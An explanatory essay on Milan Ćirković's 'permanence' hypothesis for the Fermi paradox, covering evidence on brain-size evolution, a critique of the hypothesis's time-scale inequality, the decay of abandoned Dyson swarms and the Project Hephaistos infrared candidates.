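# The "permanence" hypothesis: Milan Ćirković on intelligence as a passing adaptation and the Fermi paradox

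## Fermi's question and what the 2005 essay claims

The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other civilizations, although the age and size of the Milky Way would have given them ample time to spread through it. Astronomers, biologists and philosophers have proposed dozens of answers. One of the stranger ones comes from Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), in which intelligence is a passing adaptation that species acquire, build with for a while, and eventually live without. *Permanence* (2005), an essay by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković named after the novel, restated this idea in terms of evolutionary biology and examined how far it could explain the lack of any sign of other civilizations. The idea can be called the permanence hypothesis. It holds that intelligent tool-using species revert over long times to living without technology, so that few are detectable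 at any moment.

### Why the paradox sharpened

The paradox takes its name from a conversation around 1950. In the usual version, which Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov (2005) repeat in *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox*, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where are they?" at dinner with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. His point was that even at a fraction of the speed of light, crossing the Galaxy takes little time compared with the Galaxy's age. Ćirković and his co-authors estimate that colonizing the Galaxy, or building something visible from far away, would take roughly 10 million years, and they put the Galaxy's age at about 12 billion. A civilization with a head start of a few tens of millions of years should therefore have arrived already, or at least be visible through telescopes. Ćirković's later review, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), defines the paradox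 without reference to visitors. It is enough that nobody on Earth can detect another civilization by any means, including by spotting large engineering works around distant stars.

In 2001 the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver provided a new estimate of the head start. In *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, he calculated when Earth-like planets should have formed. Rocky planets need elements heavier than hydrogen and helium, which built up slowly as stars produced them. But stars very rich in these elements tend to have giant planets in close orbits, which probably destroyed any young Earths while moving inward. For each level of heavy elements, Lineweaver multiplied the chance of an Earth forming by the chance of it surviving, then combined the product with the history of star formation. He estimated that the average Earth-like planet is 6.4 ± 0.9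 billion years old, compared with 4.56 billion for Earth, and that about three quarters of such planets are older than ours.

Ćirković concluded that if Earth is not special in place, time or kind (an assumption called Copernicanism), other biospheres should on average be more than a billion years ahead of ours. A billion years ago Earth had only very simple organisms such as bacteria, and he asks whether we shouldn't look just as simple to an average civilization in the Galaxy.

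Ćirković used the figures a little loosely. Lineweaver calculated the 6.4 billion years for Sun-like stars in the whole universe, and Ćirković applies it to the Milky Way. He also dates the first Earth-like planets to 9.3 billion years ago, which in Lineweaver's paper is the upper end of the range containing 68% of them. *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* (2004), by Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, models the Milky Way and gives a smaller lead. It estimates that 75% of the stars suited to complex life are older than the Sun, and that the average such star is about 1 billion years older. Part of that lead comes from assuming that complex life everywhere takes about 4 billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, which excludes most young stars. They call this assumption highly speculative. When they dropped it to cover life of any kind, the average star was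 about a billion years younger than the Sun. A later model, *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015), estimates that about 77% of the candidate stars are older than the Sun, by about 3.13 billion years on average.

So the size of the lead is quite uncertain, but even a lead of 100 million years would be ten times what Fermi's argument requires.

### The Great Filter

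Ćirković adopts a version of the puzzle from *The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998). Hanson lists the steps from dead matter to a civilization that colonizes the visible universe: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and finally an explosion of colonization. Nothing we can see seems to have completed all of these steps, so one or more of them, which Hanson calls the Great Filter, must be much less probable than it looks. Humanity's prospects may be good if the filter lies behind us, but if it lies between the present and the last step, Hanson writes, "we should fear for our future".

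Ćirković says that, on Schroeder's account, most of the filter lies in the short life of the technological phase. This is one of the bleaker places for it, though it involves no catastrophe. Hanson expects colonization because life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and because the few who colonize soon outnumber the many who stay at home. Both Hanson and Schroeder reason from natural selection, but Hanson thinks the descendants who travel will prevail, while Schroeder thinks it will be those who fit the place where they already are.

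### Two views of intelligence

In the novel, humans have a faster-than-light drive and have spent centuries studying alien species and their ruins. The astrobiologist Dr. Herat calls their original expectation "providential". People had followed the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin in believing that consciousness is a basic property of complex thinking beings, and that a universal Reason would unite humanity with others at its level. The explorers instead found that a species could remain starfaring for millions of years, but that none had kept self-awareness for its whole history or evolved into a state above consciousness.

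Ćirković thinks the providential view still dominates SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He concedes that this is ironic, since most SETI researchers are agnostics who would be surprised to be grouped with Teilhard, and Teilhard himself for most of his life thought intelligence elsewhere too improbable to dwell on. In the secular version of the view, intelligence should stand out because it is unlike anything else in nature and changes its surroundings on purpose.

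Schroeder does not name the alternative. Ćirković calls it adaptationist, after a position in evolutionary biology, and takes his definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *Philosophy of Biology*. Sober defines adaptationism as the thesis that a model describing selection and ignoring every other process can explain most observable traits in most populations. Many critics of adaptationism would grant that selection played a part, even an important one, in a trait's evolution. The thesis is stronger than that, but "most" still allows exceptions, and selection can act only on variants that actually occur. Sober's example is that zebras will not evolve machine guns to use against lions. The rival position, pluralism, also gives weight to historical accident and to the limits that genes and development impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* further separates adaptationism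 as a claim about nature from the claims that explaining adaptations is biology's central task and that looking for them first is the best research method. The three often appear together, but only the claim about nature bears on alien civilizations.

As Ćirković reconstructs Schroeder's argument, intelligence is an adaptive trait like any other, and adaptive traits disappear once the environment has changed enough to remove their advantage. Since environments always change, intelligence would disappear in the long run. Sober's definition covers only the first premise, because it concerns how to explain the traits that populations have and implies nothing about how long they will keep them. The hypothesis also depends on the prediction that those traits will be lost, which the definition does not include.

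### Crocodiles, Disbuilders and the three stages

Schroeder's main illustration is the crocodile. People could move into the crocodiles' swamp, using equipment to live under water or pumps to keep the ground dry. This works as long as their society can maintain the equipment. Over thousands or millions of years there will be uprisings, system failures and religious wars, and when one of them interrupts the upkeep, the crocodiles will retake the swamp, because they need only swim and eat to survive.

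The same character also argues that consciousness evolved for dealing with the unforeseen, and that whatever a species masters becomes instinct. Our ancestors presumably had to think hard about throwing a spear, which we now do without thinking. A species that mastered physics would handle quantum mechanics by instinct too, and might one day keep its whole infrastructure running without thought.

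Ćirković quotes the two passages together without distinguishing them, but they have different consequences for the Fermi paradox. A species that ran transmitters and power stations by instinct would be just as visible as one that ran them by thinking. Only the crocodile argument, in which the technology itself disappears, would explain why we detect nothing. Ćirković also cites the palaeontologist David Raup, who speculated in 1987 that animals on other planets might evolve radio communication by natural selection, and that their signals would last much longer than those of intelligent beings, whose habits change with their culture. If Raup were right, unthinking life could be the most common radio source in the Galaxy.

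Ćirković's diagram of the process has three stages. The first is direct adaptation, in which a species survives on its home planet through its own body and instincts. An intelligent species can live this way for a long time; *Homo sapiens* did so for most of its several hundred thousand years. The species then moves rather quickly to technological adaptation, in which it has spread over many planets and survives through tools and the society that maintains them. This stage is less stable and eventually gives way to reversion, in which the habitats lose touch with one another and the inhabitants of each return to direct adaptation. The decline is much slower than the rise, and something may interrupt or even halt it for a while, but in his account the general trend is inescapable. He regards the result as equivalent to the extinction of the original species, although its descendants live on.

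The novel illustrates the whole process with the Disbuilders, a civilization about 3 billion years old. They studied the starfaring species before them, found that all had declined in the same way, and tried to escape that fate. Over the ages, "fitter offspring" without tools, culture or historical records replaced them on all their worlds. Conscious spacefarers could always return and easily retake a planet, but given enough time they would be replaced again. A newly settled planet has no crocodiles, so competitors that need no technology have to come from among the settlers' own descendants, as happened to the Disbuilders.

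If a technological phase lasts roughly 5 million years and the Galaxy has been habitable for roughly 5 billion, each civilization is detectable for about a thousandth of that time. Intelligence could then arise often and still be scarce at any given moment.

### Why faster evolution does not help

SETI researchers have usually assumed that civilizations that evolve quickly are easier to detect, because they should climb the Kardashev scale. The scale runs from Type I, roughly present humanity, to Type II, which commands the resources of its planetary system and can build a Dyson sphere (a structure or swarm that captures most of a star's light), to Type III, which does the same for a galaxy. Ćirković reports that in Schroeder's picture the speed of evolution does not affect how many civilizations we could find or how old they would be, because a species that evolves faster also declines faster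 into a state without consciousness. He does not derive this, but the reasoning is presumably that adaptation to local conditions continues after technology begins, so a lineage that changes quickly will also be quick to produce descendants who can do without tools.

The argument also limits how far adaptation can go, since an organism can do no better than fit its environment perfectly. Schroeder suggests that in the great majority of habitats, a perfect fit includes neither tool-making nor star travel. None of the novel's species ever rose above consciousness, because no environment required it. On this view, intelligence has almost no influence on the history of the cosmos.

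The argument depends heavily on the word "fitter", and Ćirković sees the difficulty. He reprints an 1830 cartoon by the geologist Henry De la Beche, in which a Professor Ichthyosaurus of the far future lectures on a human skull and wonders how the creature managed to eat with such poor teeth and jaws. The professor could take human extinction as proof that humans were badly adapted. Ćirković grants that this is partly circular, and adds that palaeontologists explain most past extinctions in the same way. The circularity is more serious for the hypothesis than he allows, because the success of the toolless descendants explains nothing unless someone can say in advance what makes them fitter.

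### What the essay does not claim

Ćirković insists that he is not promoting the scenario as *the* solution to the paradox, because doing so in the present state of ignorance would be "a disservice to serious astrobiological endeavor". He says he clearly sees its flaws, including the possibility that a civilization might plan layer upon layer of safeguards against its own decline. Paul Gilster, who summarized the essay that summer in Centauri Dreams' *A Novel Solution to Fermi's Paradox* (2005), likewise wrote that Ćirković wanted the idea to have wider scrutiny. The argument requires only that culture make no difference to the history of a species in the long run, not that genes dictate culture.

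Under the permanence hypothesis, a civilization disappears and only its biological descendants remain, so the essay is not about civilizations that hide or choose restraint. The Disbuilders fought their decline, and their descendants have nothing to conceal. The hypothesis is easily confused with two other ideas in which the civilization survives. Ćirković argued in other papers (2006, 2008) for compact civilizations, which stay small and efficient by design. Schroeder is also known for the idea, discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Stapledon's Hawk* (2022), that advanced technology may become indistinguishable from nature.

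### The title and its history

Ćirković finds the hypothesis depressing, in a sense more so than scenarios in which intelligence destroys itself, since self-destruction at least shows that intelligence is powerful. He ends by reading Schroeder's title as "a monumental irony", because evolutionary change is everywhere in the universe and intelligence is "anything but permanent".

Anders Sandberg pointed the novel out to Ćirković in Novi Sad in July 2003. Ćirković released a preprint of his essay in August 2004, and the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published it in early 2005 (volume 58, pages 62–70) as *Permanence – An Adaptationist Solution to Fermi's Paradox?* By March of that year, he and two Belgrade biologists, Ivana Dragićević and Tanja Berić-Bjedov, had submitted a critical companion paper to the *Serbian Astronomical Journal*, in which they judge the solution "ultimately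 quite unlikely".

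## Does evolution discard intelligence?

Neither Schroeder nor Ćirković sets out the biological argument step by step. It seems to need five premises:

1. Intelligence is an adaptation, which natural selection produced because it helped its owners survive and reproduce.
2. Populations lose an adaptation once it stops being an advantage.
3. Technology removes the pressure that favoured intelligence.
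4. Skills that a species has fully mastered become instinct.
5. Descendants who need no tools eventually replace those who do.

Ćirković and colleagues added the premise about technology later, in their companion paper. They write that tool-makers change their surroundings and so "flatten" the fitness landscape, which describes how reproductive success varies with an organism's traits. On a flat landscape, more intelligent individuals leave no more offspring than less intelligent ones.

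The safest of these claims is that intelligence is an adaptation. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) reports an analysis of 233 skulls of humans and their extinct relatives. Brain volume roughly doubled between early *Homo* and recent *Homo sapiens*, in alternating phases of stability and increase that differ significantly from random change. Selection is the obvious explanation for such growth in an organ that uses so much energy, though it may not have favoured everything a civilization needs. Ćirković mentions that Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought music and abstract mathematics had no adaptive use. They may be by-products of abilities that were useful for other reasons. If so, they could last as long as those abilities stay useful, even if they bring no advantage themselves.

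### What blind fish can show

Populations do lose traits. The Mexican tetra has good eyes in the rivers of Texas and Mexico, but its cave populations are blind after 20,000 years or more in darkness, according to *Expression of extraocular opsin genes and light-dependent basal activity of blind cavefish*. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated how much energy the missing eyes would have used. They measured the oxygen that the eyes and the visual parts of the brain consume, as National Geographic's *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution* (2015) describes. Vision accounted for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish but 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because eyes and brain grow more slowly than the body.

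These savings don't prove that selection removed the eyes. Darwin attributed the loss to disuse, which later biologists explained by neutral mutation. Once sight makes no difference to survival, damaging mutations in the genes for eyes accumulate by chance. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* reports that most researchers favoured this explanation until genetic and developmental studies began to support selection. The energy argument also assumes that food is scarce. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that few studies have checked this in the tetra's caves, and that one very experienced observer doubted it.

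Another cave fish, *Eigenmannia*, produces electric fields that can use up to a quarter of its energy, yet these are on average stronger than those of its surface relatives. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that the cave has enough food and that the fish's eyes probably decayed neutrally. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches* (2025), a study of a blind loach, suggests that vision genes decayed partly through neutral mutation, while selection strengthened the genes for smell.

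Either process would suit the permanence hypothesis. If disuse is enough, intelligence only has to become useless, and if selection is needed, large brains use so much energy that losing them would then be an advantage. But the fish lost their eyes where sight was useless to all of them for thousands of years, and they could not light the cave. A technological species can alter its surroundings, and some of its members must stay intelligent to keep the equipment working. The tetra as a species has not gone blind either, since the river populations still see.

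Domestic animals are a closer comparison because they live in an environment maintained by technology. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* compared 92 skulls of wild, captive, feral and domestic pigs. Domestic pigs had brains 18% smaller than those of wild boar, a much smaller difference than the 30–40% reported in earlier work. The brains of pigs that had gone wild in Australia shrank further, probably because of drought and scarce food. This suggests that brains can shrink in a protected environment and stay small after the protection ends. The comparison is limited, however, because people maintained the pigs' environment, while a civilization has to maintain its own.

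### Did human brains shrink?

Humans are the only available test of whether technology relaxes selection for intelligence, and the evidence is disputed. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 987 skulls, the oldest from an ape that lived almost 10 million years ago, and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that complex societies store knowledge in the group, as ant colonies do, so individuals can manage with smaller brains.

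Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that 578 of the skulls dated from the last 100 years and only 23 from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. They also noted that the analysis pooled skulls from around the world, although farming began at different times in different regions. They kept only the modern human skulls, averaged them within each century, and looked for a change in trend over the last 300,000 and the last 30,000 years. They found none and concluded that brain size had been remarkably stable.

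DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, replied that averaging by century gives one unusual skull from a thinly sampled period the same weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They dropped a questionable collection, added skulls from the missing period, and compared humans from before and after the end of the last ice age. Brains in the older group averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, and the loss since then was 100–150 cubic centimetres. The difference remained when they used another researcher's set of 5,288 skulls from 122 populations instead.

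The evidence that brains shrank therefore looks fairly good, but the evidence that they shrank 3,000 years ago looks much weaker, because comparing two averages cannot show when the change happened. The cause is also uncertain. Bodies became smaller over the same period, although *Shrunken Social Brains?* cites work finding that brains shrank more than smaller bodies would explain. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which brain size peaks about 180,000 years ago and then falls by about 20 grams. If the model is right, some of the decline began long before farming.

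The bigger difficulty for the permanence hypothesis is that technology advanced while brains were shrinking, so a smaller brain need not be a step towards life without technology. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* takes this pattern as evidence that brain size is a poor measure of ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, close to that of a great ape, and according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* it still made sophisticated tools.

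Over longer periods, the trend is the opposite. Brains grew during the same two million years in which stone tools developed. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that most of this growth took place within species, and that it was faster in more recent lineages. If early technology affected selection for intelligence, it probably strengthened that selection. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that stone tools offer little protection, and that selection for intelligence weakens only with medicine, stored food and machines. That may be true, but it leaves at most a few thousand years of evidence for a process that is supposed to take millions.

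### Losing consciousness and losing technology

The claim that mastered skills become instinct confuses practising a skill until it is automatic with evolving to be born with it. A person who practises throwing soon does it without thinking, but each child still has to learn. For a skill to become inborn, conditions must stay the same for many generations, and people born with more of it must leave more descendants. This could plausibly happen with throwing, but it is hard to see how it would happen with quantum mechanics, because few people need it to have children and the technology that uses it changes within a lifetime.

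Even if a species did lose consciousness in this way, it could still travel between the stars, so its technology would remain visible. It would also be harder to displace than a conscious species, because it could build pumps as instinctively as crocodiles swim. The premise that technology becomes instinctive therefore weakens the premise that the species would be replaced, since inborn technology would be the least likely to disappear.

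David Raup's 1987 paper, *Unconscious intelligence in the universe*, leads to the same problem. If animals could evolve radio, Ćirković asks, what other technology could evolution not produce? This is good support for the view that consciousness matters less than people suppose, but it makes the silence more puzzling. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković calls Schroeder's idea the "rare mind" hypothesis. The label is misleading because minds could be rare even in a Galaxy full of machines.

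Ćirković names the Russian astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov, who published *On the Problem of the Super Reason in Astrophysics* (1997), as another precursor. Lipunov starts by calculating how much a civilization would grow over the age of the universe, which he takes to be 10 billion years. If it grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 100 years, its total growth is *e* to the power of 100 million, or roughly 1 followed by 43 million zeros. No uncertainty about planets or biology could offset such a large number, so the period of growth must be short everywhere and end for the same reason.

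In an essay on Русский переплет's *Super Ratio* page, Lipunov credits the writer V. Khlumov with a possible reason. In Khlumov's account, intelligence exists to understand things and loses interest in whatever it has understood. If the universe is simple, a civilization will learn all the laws of nature within a few thousand years and then perish because it has nothing new to learn. Natural selection plays no part in this, and the end comes far sooner than in Schroeder's account. Ćirković presents the idea as Lipunov's view as well as Khlumov's, but Lipunov offers it only as a possibility. He then doubts that intelligence is a dead end, and finishes by arguing for a superintelligence that he identifies with God.

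### Replacement and safeguards

The argument depends mainly on the premise about replacement, which Schroeder weakens by letting spacefarers retake lost planets easily. Their toolless descendants win only because they are still there whenever the spacefarers falter. The outcome therefore depends on how often settled worlds lose technology compared with how often they regain it. If worlds lose it at a rate *a* and regain it at a rate *b*, the share that has it settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*). For that share to be one in a thousand, *a* must be about a thousand times *b*. That ratio is hard to reconcile with easy reconquest, at least while some worlds still have ships.

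The objection Ćirković considered in both papers concerns the same balance. An advanced civilization could build "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each taking over when all those inside it have failed. Ćirković and his co-authors accept that each mechanism will eventually fail, but they see no reason why the whole system should if it is large enough and its builders keep adding to it.

A civilization can last indefinitely, but only if its builders keep adding safeguards and those safeguards improve fast enough. Suppose the risk of permanent decline stays at 1% per million years. The chance of surviving a billion years is then about 1 in 23,000. If the builders instead halve the risk every million years, the total risk over all future time is less than 2%.

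The best reply is that the guardians are also subject to evolution. If people who neglect the safeguards have more children than people who maintain them, the safeguards will all decay together, however many there are. This is a serious point, but it assumes that the civilization would not notice a slow, predictable change in its own population. The Disbuilders did notice and failed anyway, but Schroeder doesn't explain why they had to fail.

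Ćirković and his co-authors notice that the permanence hypothesis awkwardly resembles orthogenesis, a theory biologists abandoned long ago. Its supporters believed that each lineage follows an inbuilt course from youth through maturity to old age. They cited sabre-toothed cats, whose teeth supposedly grew longer over generations until they got in the way of feeding. Because the permanence hypothesis is built on natural selection, it should make decline depend on circumstances. Instead, it treats decline as inescapable, which brings back the fixed life course that natural selection was meant to replace.

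### The companion paper's other objections

Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov say that none of their arguments is decisive but that together the arguments make the hypothesis quite unlikely. The arguments vary a good deal in strength.

The most damaging objection gets only a few lines near the end of the paper. Citing the biologist Nikola Tucić, Ćirković and his coauthors suggest that intelligence is less an adaptation than a form of adaptability, the capacity to remain or become suited to changing conditions. If intelligence is useful for coping with change, as Schroeder's own character implies, then the constant change that was supposed to remove it should preserve it. A defender can reply that general capacities also have disadvantages, and that brains have shrunk in several primate lineages. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* finds that even the tiny brain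 of *Homo floresiensis* could fit that pattern, if the species had certain ancestors and weighed 16 to 24 kilograms. So selection can reduce a general capacity, but it would remove one permanently only if the environment stopped changing in unexpected ways or technology handled every such change without anyone's help.

Another objection is that later evolution may not be Darwinian. The historian Stephen Dick has argued that cultural evolution could produce a postbiological universe, in which most intelligence belongs to machines and genes no longer govern change. The palaeontologist Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach divide the history of life into six broad stages, from the origin of life to intelligence and technology, each of which opened new ways of living. Ćirković and his co-authors propose postbiological evolution as a seventh stage. They consider it a fallacy of induction to assume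 that natural selection will keep directing everything because it has done so until now. They add that mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas people change their tools and customs on purpose.

Even when machines are designed for a purpose, selection will act on them as it does on animals if they copy themselves with variations and some variants leave more copies than others. A lineage of machines that dropped resource-intensive thinking might well outnumber one that kept it. Machines could escape this by copying themselves so accurately that there was almost no variation for selection to act on. Nobody knows whether any would, but a hypothesis that treats reversion as inescapable requires that none do.

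The argument about knowledge is weaker. Ćirković and his co-authors say the hypothesis requires a "right wall", a maximum of complexity beyond which intelligent beings have nothing more to learn. They argue against such a limit by citing Gödel's theorem, which implies that no fixed set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic, and cosmological theories with infinitely many regions beyond the visible universe. They anticipate the reply that only useful knowledge counts and that it is finite, and they answer that usefulness depends on culture and circumstance.

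Physics offers a better reply. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that any civilization can recover only a finite amount of information over the whole history of the universe. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* also concludes that knowledge must stop accumulating, because the number of possible messages is finite. Ćirković himself had estimated an upper limit on information processing, with Marina Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*. But limits on the whole future of the universe can't explain why the Galaxy is silent now. The dispute matters for Khlumov, whose civilizations run out of things to learn, but hardly at all for the crocodile example, because the people displaced from the swamp would still have plenty to discover.

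Mass extinctions raise a different doubt. The fossil record shows five great extinctions, and Raup argued that surviving such events depends more on luck than on good genes. Ćirković and his co-authors infer that adaptationism cannot explain in the Milky Way what it cannot explain on Earth, since bursts of gamma rays might sterilize many planets at once. But a civilization that dies by bad luck is as silent as one that reverts, so catastrophes would add to the effect of reversion without refuting the hypothesis. The same passage contains a stronger objection to the hypothesis. The most specialized animals suffered worst when an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, while the unspecialized mammals had room to adapt. Descendants who fit one planet perfectly would be specialists of this kind, whereas a species with spacecraft might have deflected the asteroid.

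The last objection is that some biologists apply a double standard. George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr thought intelligence so improbable that evolution would hardly produce it twice, which makes its appearance a matter of contingency. Simon Conway Morris emphasizes convergence, the tendency of separate lineages to evolve similar solutions, and expects something like intelligence to evolve repeatedly. Ćirković and his co-authors insist that nobody can use contingency to explain an empty Galaxy and also accept the adaptationist solution, which requires intelligence to arise often. They are right, but Schroeder does not combine the two. Many starfaring species have evolved in his Galaxy, and the hypothesis concerns only what happened to them afterwards.

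## What astronomical searches can show

Even if the biological objections fail and evolution does discard intelligence, the permanence hypothesis must fit the ages of the planets, because a civilization halfway through its decline could be as visible as one at its height. Ćirković and colleagues tried to express this requirement as an inequality, but their inequality is incorrect.

### How fast must a civilization decline?

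Their method is to add up the stages in a planet's history. In simpler letters than theirs, *P* is the age of the Galaxy when the planet forms, *B* is the time evolution takes to produce tool-makers, and *R* is the time those tool-makers take to reach the height of their technology. *D* is the time their descendants take to revert, and *T* is the age of the Galaxy now. If civilizations never declined, a planet would be silent only if its civilization had yet to appear:

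*P* + *B* + *R* ≥ *T*

The paper then adds the decline. It also adds the time needed to colonize the Galaxy or build something visible, which is short enough to ignore here:

*P* + *B* + *R* + *D* ≥ *T*

Ćirković and his co-authors remark that this is easier to satisfy than the first inequality. That is true, but it is the wrong condition. A planet meets it whenever its civilization has not finished declining, so a civilization at its peak today would pass, and a slower decline would make passing easier. Silence requires the decline to be over. The correct condition for a civilization that has come and gone is

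*P* + *B* + *R* + *D* < *T*

and a planet is silent if it meets either this condition or the first one.

The numbers contain a second error. The paper concludes that *B* + *R* + *D* must be at least 3.7 billion years for the oldest planets, but it also says those planets formed 9.3 billion years ago, which leaves 9.3 billion years for the three stages. It gives *P* for Earth as 4.5 billion years, which is Earth's age, but a Galaxy now 12 billion years old was about 7.5 billion years old when Earth formed. The same mistake may explain the 3.7 billion figure, which equals a Galaxy age of 13 billion years minus 9.3 billion.

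With both errors corrected, the condition is easy to meet. If technology appears 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, as it did on Earth, civilizations on the oldest planets have had 4.8 billion years to decline. Those on a planet 6.4 billion years old, the average that Ćirković uses, have had 1.9 billion. The paper lists time-scales among the difficulties of the hypothesis, but both periods are far longer than a technological phase that probably lasts millions of years.

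The condition is strict only for civilizations that appeared shortly before ours. A civilization that arose 5 million years before ours must have vanished within 5 million years of appearing. If civilizations are common enough, some will always have appeared that recently, so the hypothesis depends on how many there are.

### How many would be visible at once?

The average number of civilizations visible at any moment is the rate at which they appear multiplied by the time each stays visible. Suppose they have appeared at a steady rate over 9.3 billion years and each is visible for 1 million years. If fewer than about 9,300 have appeared in total, the average number visible at a time is below one. If each is visible for 5 million years, the limit is 1,860. These limits are rough, since an average of one still leaves a 37% chance of seeing none.

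Thousands of civilizations could therefore have come and gone unseen, but only if their works disappeared with them. Ćirković and his co-authors object that a Dyson sphere should remain after its builders revert, much as the pyramids have outlasted theirs, and that a technological peak lasting millions of years leaves plenty of time to build one. They quote the Roman poet Lucretius, who argued that the world must be young because no monuments recall any deeds before the Trojan War. If Dyson spheres last 1 billion years, the limit in the illustration falls from 9,300 civilizations to about nine.

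### Would an abandoned Dyson sphere last?

The comparison with the pyramids now looks doubtful. A solid shell around a star would be too weak to hold together, so a Dyson sphere would have to be a swarm of separate objects in orbit. Lacki (2025) calculated in *Ground to Dust* that if nobody steers these objects, they collide, and their fragments hit others at high speed and produce more fragments, until the whole swarm is dust. The time before an object is hit is roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the star that the swarm covers. A complete swarm at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun would therefore destroy itself within about a year if its orbits were random.

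Careful builders would choose orbits that do not cross, but planets and companion stars would pull the orbits out of line, typically within millions of years. Even a sparse swarm of 340 Earth-sized plates, just enough for one to pass in front of the star from every viewing direction, would last only about a million years in random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun. Lacki estimates that if every Sun-like star had once had such a swarm, about one in 20,000 would still have it. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a long-abandoned swarm that cannot steer or repair itself will inevitably be destroyed.

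A sparse swarm, however, could last about as long as the Solar System if it orbited more than 40 times as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun. Robots could also maintain a swarm after its builders were gone, perhaps by copying themselves and mining nearby asteroids for material. But Lacki wonders whether such robots might evolve to ignore the swarm and let it be destroyed, which would extend the permanence hypothesis to machines.

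A billion years is therefore far too long a lifetime for most swarms. If a swarm outlasts its builders by 3 million years, and the builders were visible for 1 million, the limit in the illustration is about 2,300 civilizations instead of nine. The artefact objection still makes the hypothesis harder to defend, but it lowers the limit by a factor of four instead of a thousand.

The dust itself might last longer. In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) propose looking for it in lunar soil, which has been collecting material for about 4 billion years. Stars at least as bright as the Sun would blow some of the debris into interstellar space, where the researchers calculate that grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius could survive for 100 million years or more. Unlike a telescope, this search could detect civilizations that ended billions of years ago, the kind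 the hypothesis predicts.

If laboratories could recognize every artificial grain, finding none in a cubic metre of soil would mean that suitable stars had each released, on average, less than about a tenth of an Earth mass of such dust over 10 billion years. This would be a weak limit. Lacki puts the mass of a complete swarm at Earth's distance at about 47 Earth masses, if its parts have the same mass per unit area as a layer of water one metre deep. Even if all of that escaped as dust, the limit would allow one destroyed swarm for every 470 suitable stars, or some 6 million among the roughly 3 billion such stars that Pinault and colleagues count in the Galaxy.

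### What the infrared searches found

The waste heat from a Dyson sphere should make its star look too bright in the infrared. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, published a search of about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). It combined measurements from the Gaia satellite, the 2MASS survey and the infrared satellite WISE. Seven looked like stars with partial Dyson spheres around them. All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, cool and very common.

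In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three weaker candidates and found that all ten stars are otherwise ordinary. Dust around a young star can produce similar heat, but the five stars whose spectra they took showed no signs of youth. The heat could also have come from distant galaxies that happened to lie behind the stars. Some galaxies contain so much dust that they are faint in visible light and bright in the infrared. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at one of the relevant wavelengths and 12 at the other, so it could easily merge such a galaxy with a star.

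In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked nine of the stars against older images and radio surveys. They had already examined the tenth. They looked for objects near each star and measured whether the infrared light was centred on it. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of two candidates. The table lists these results alongside the Dyson sphere that would best fit each star's infrared light.

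| Candidate | Temperature of sphere (kelvin) | Starlight captured | Evidence of a background object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 | 8% | Suggestive: a radio source nearby |
| B | 275 | 7% | Strong: a radio source at the infrared position |
| C | 187 | 14% | Strong: a companion 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 | 16% | Confirmed: a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | 180 | 8% | Confirmed: a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
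| F | 176 | 17% | Marginal |
| G | 100 | 13% | Confirmed: an active galaxy over 5 arcseconds away |
| H | 130 | 10% | Marginal |
| I | 99 | 15% | None obvious |
| J | 114 | 6% | Marginal |

The Webb images show a second object beside both D and E. This rules out a Dyson sphere as the source in both cases, because a sphere with the right temperature would lie so close to its star that Webb could not separate the two. Candidate I may also be contaminated. Ren and colleagues found no obvious contamination around it, but they had found none around D either.

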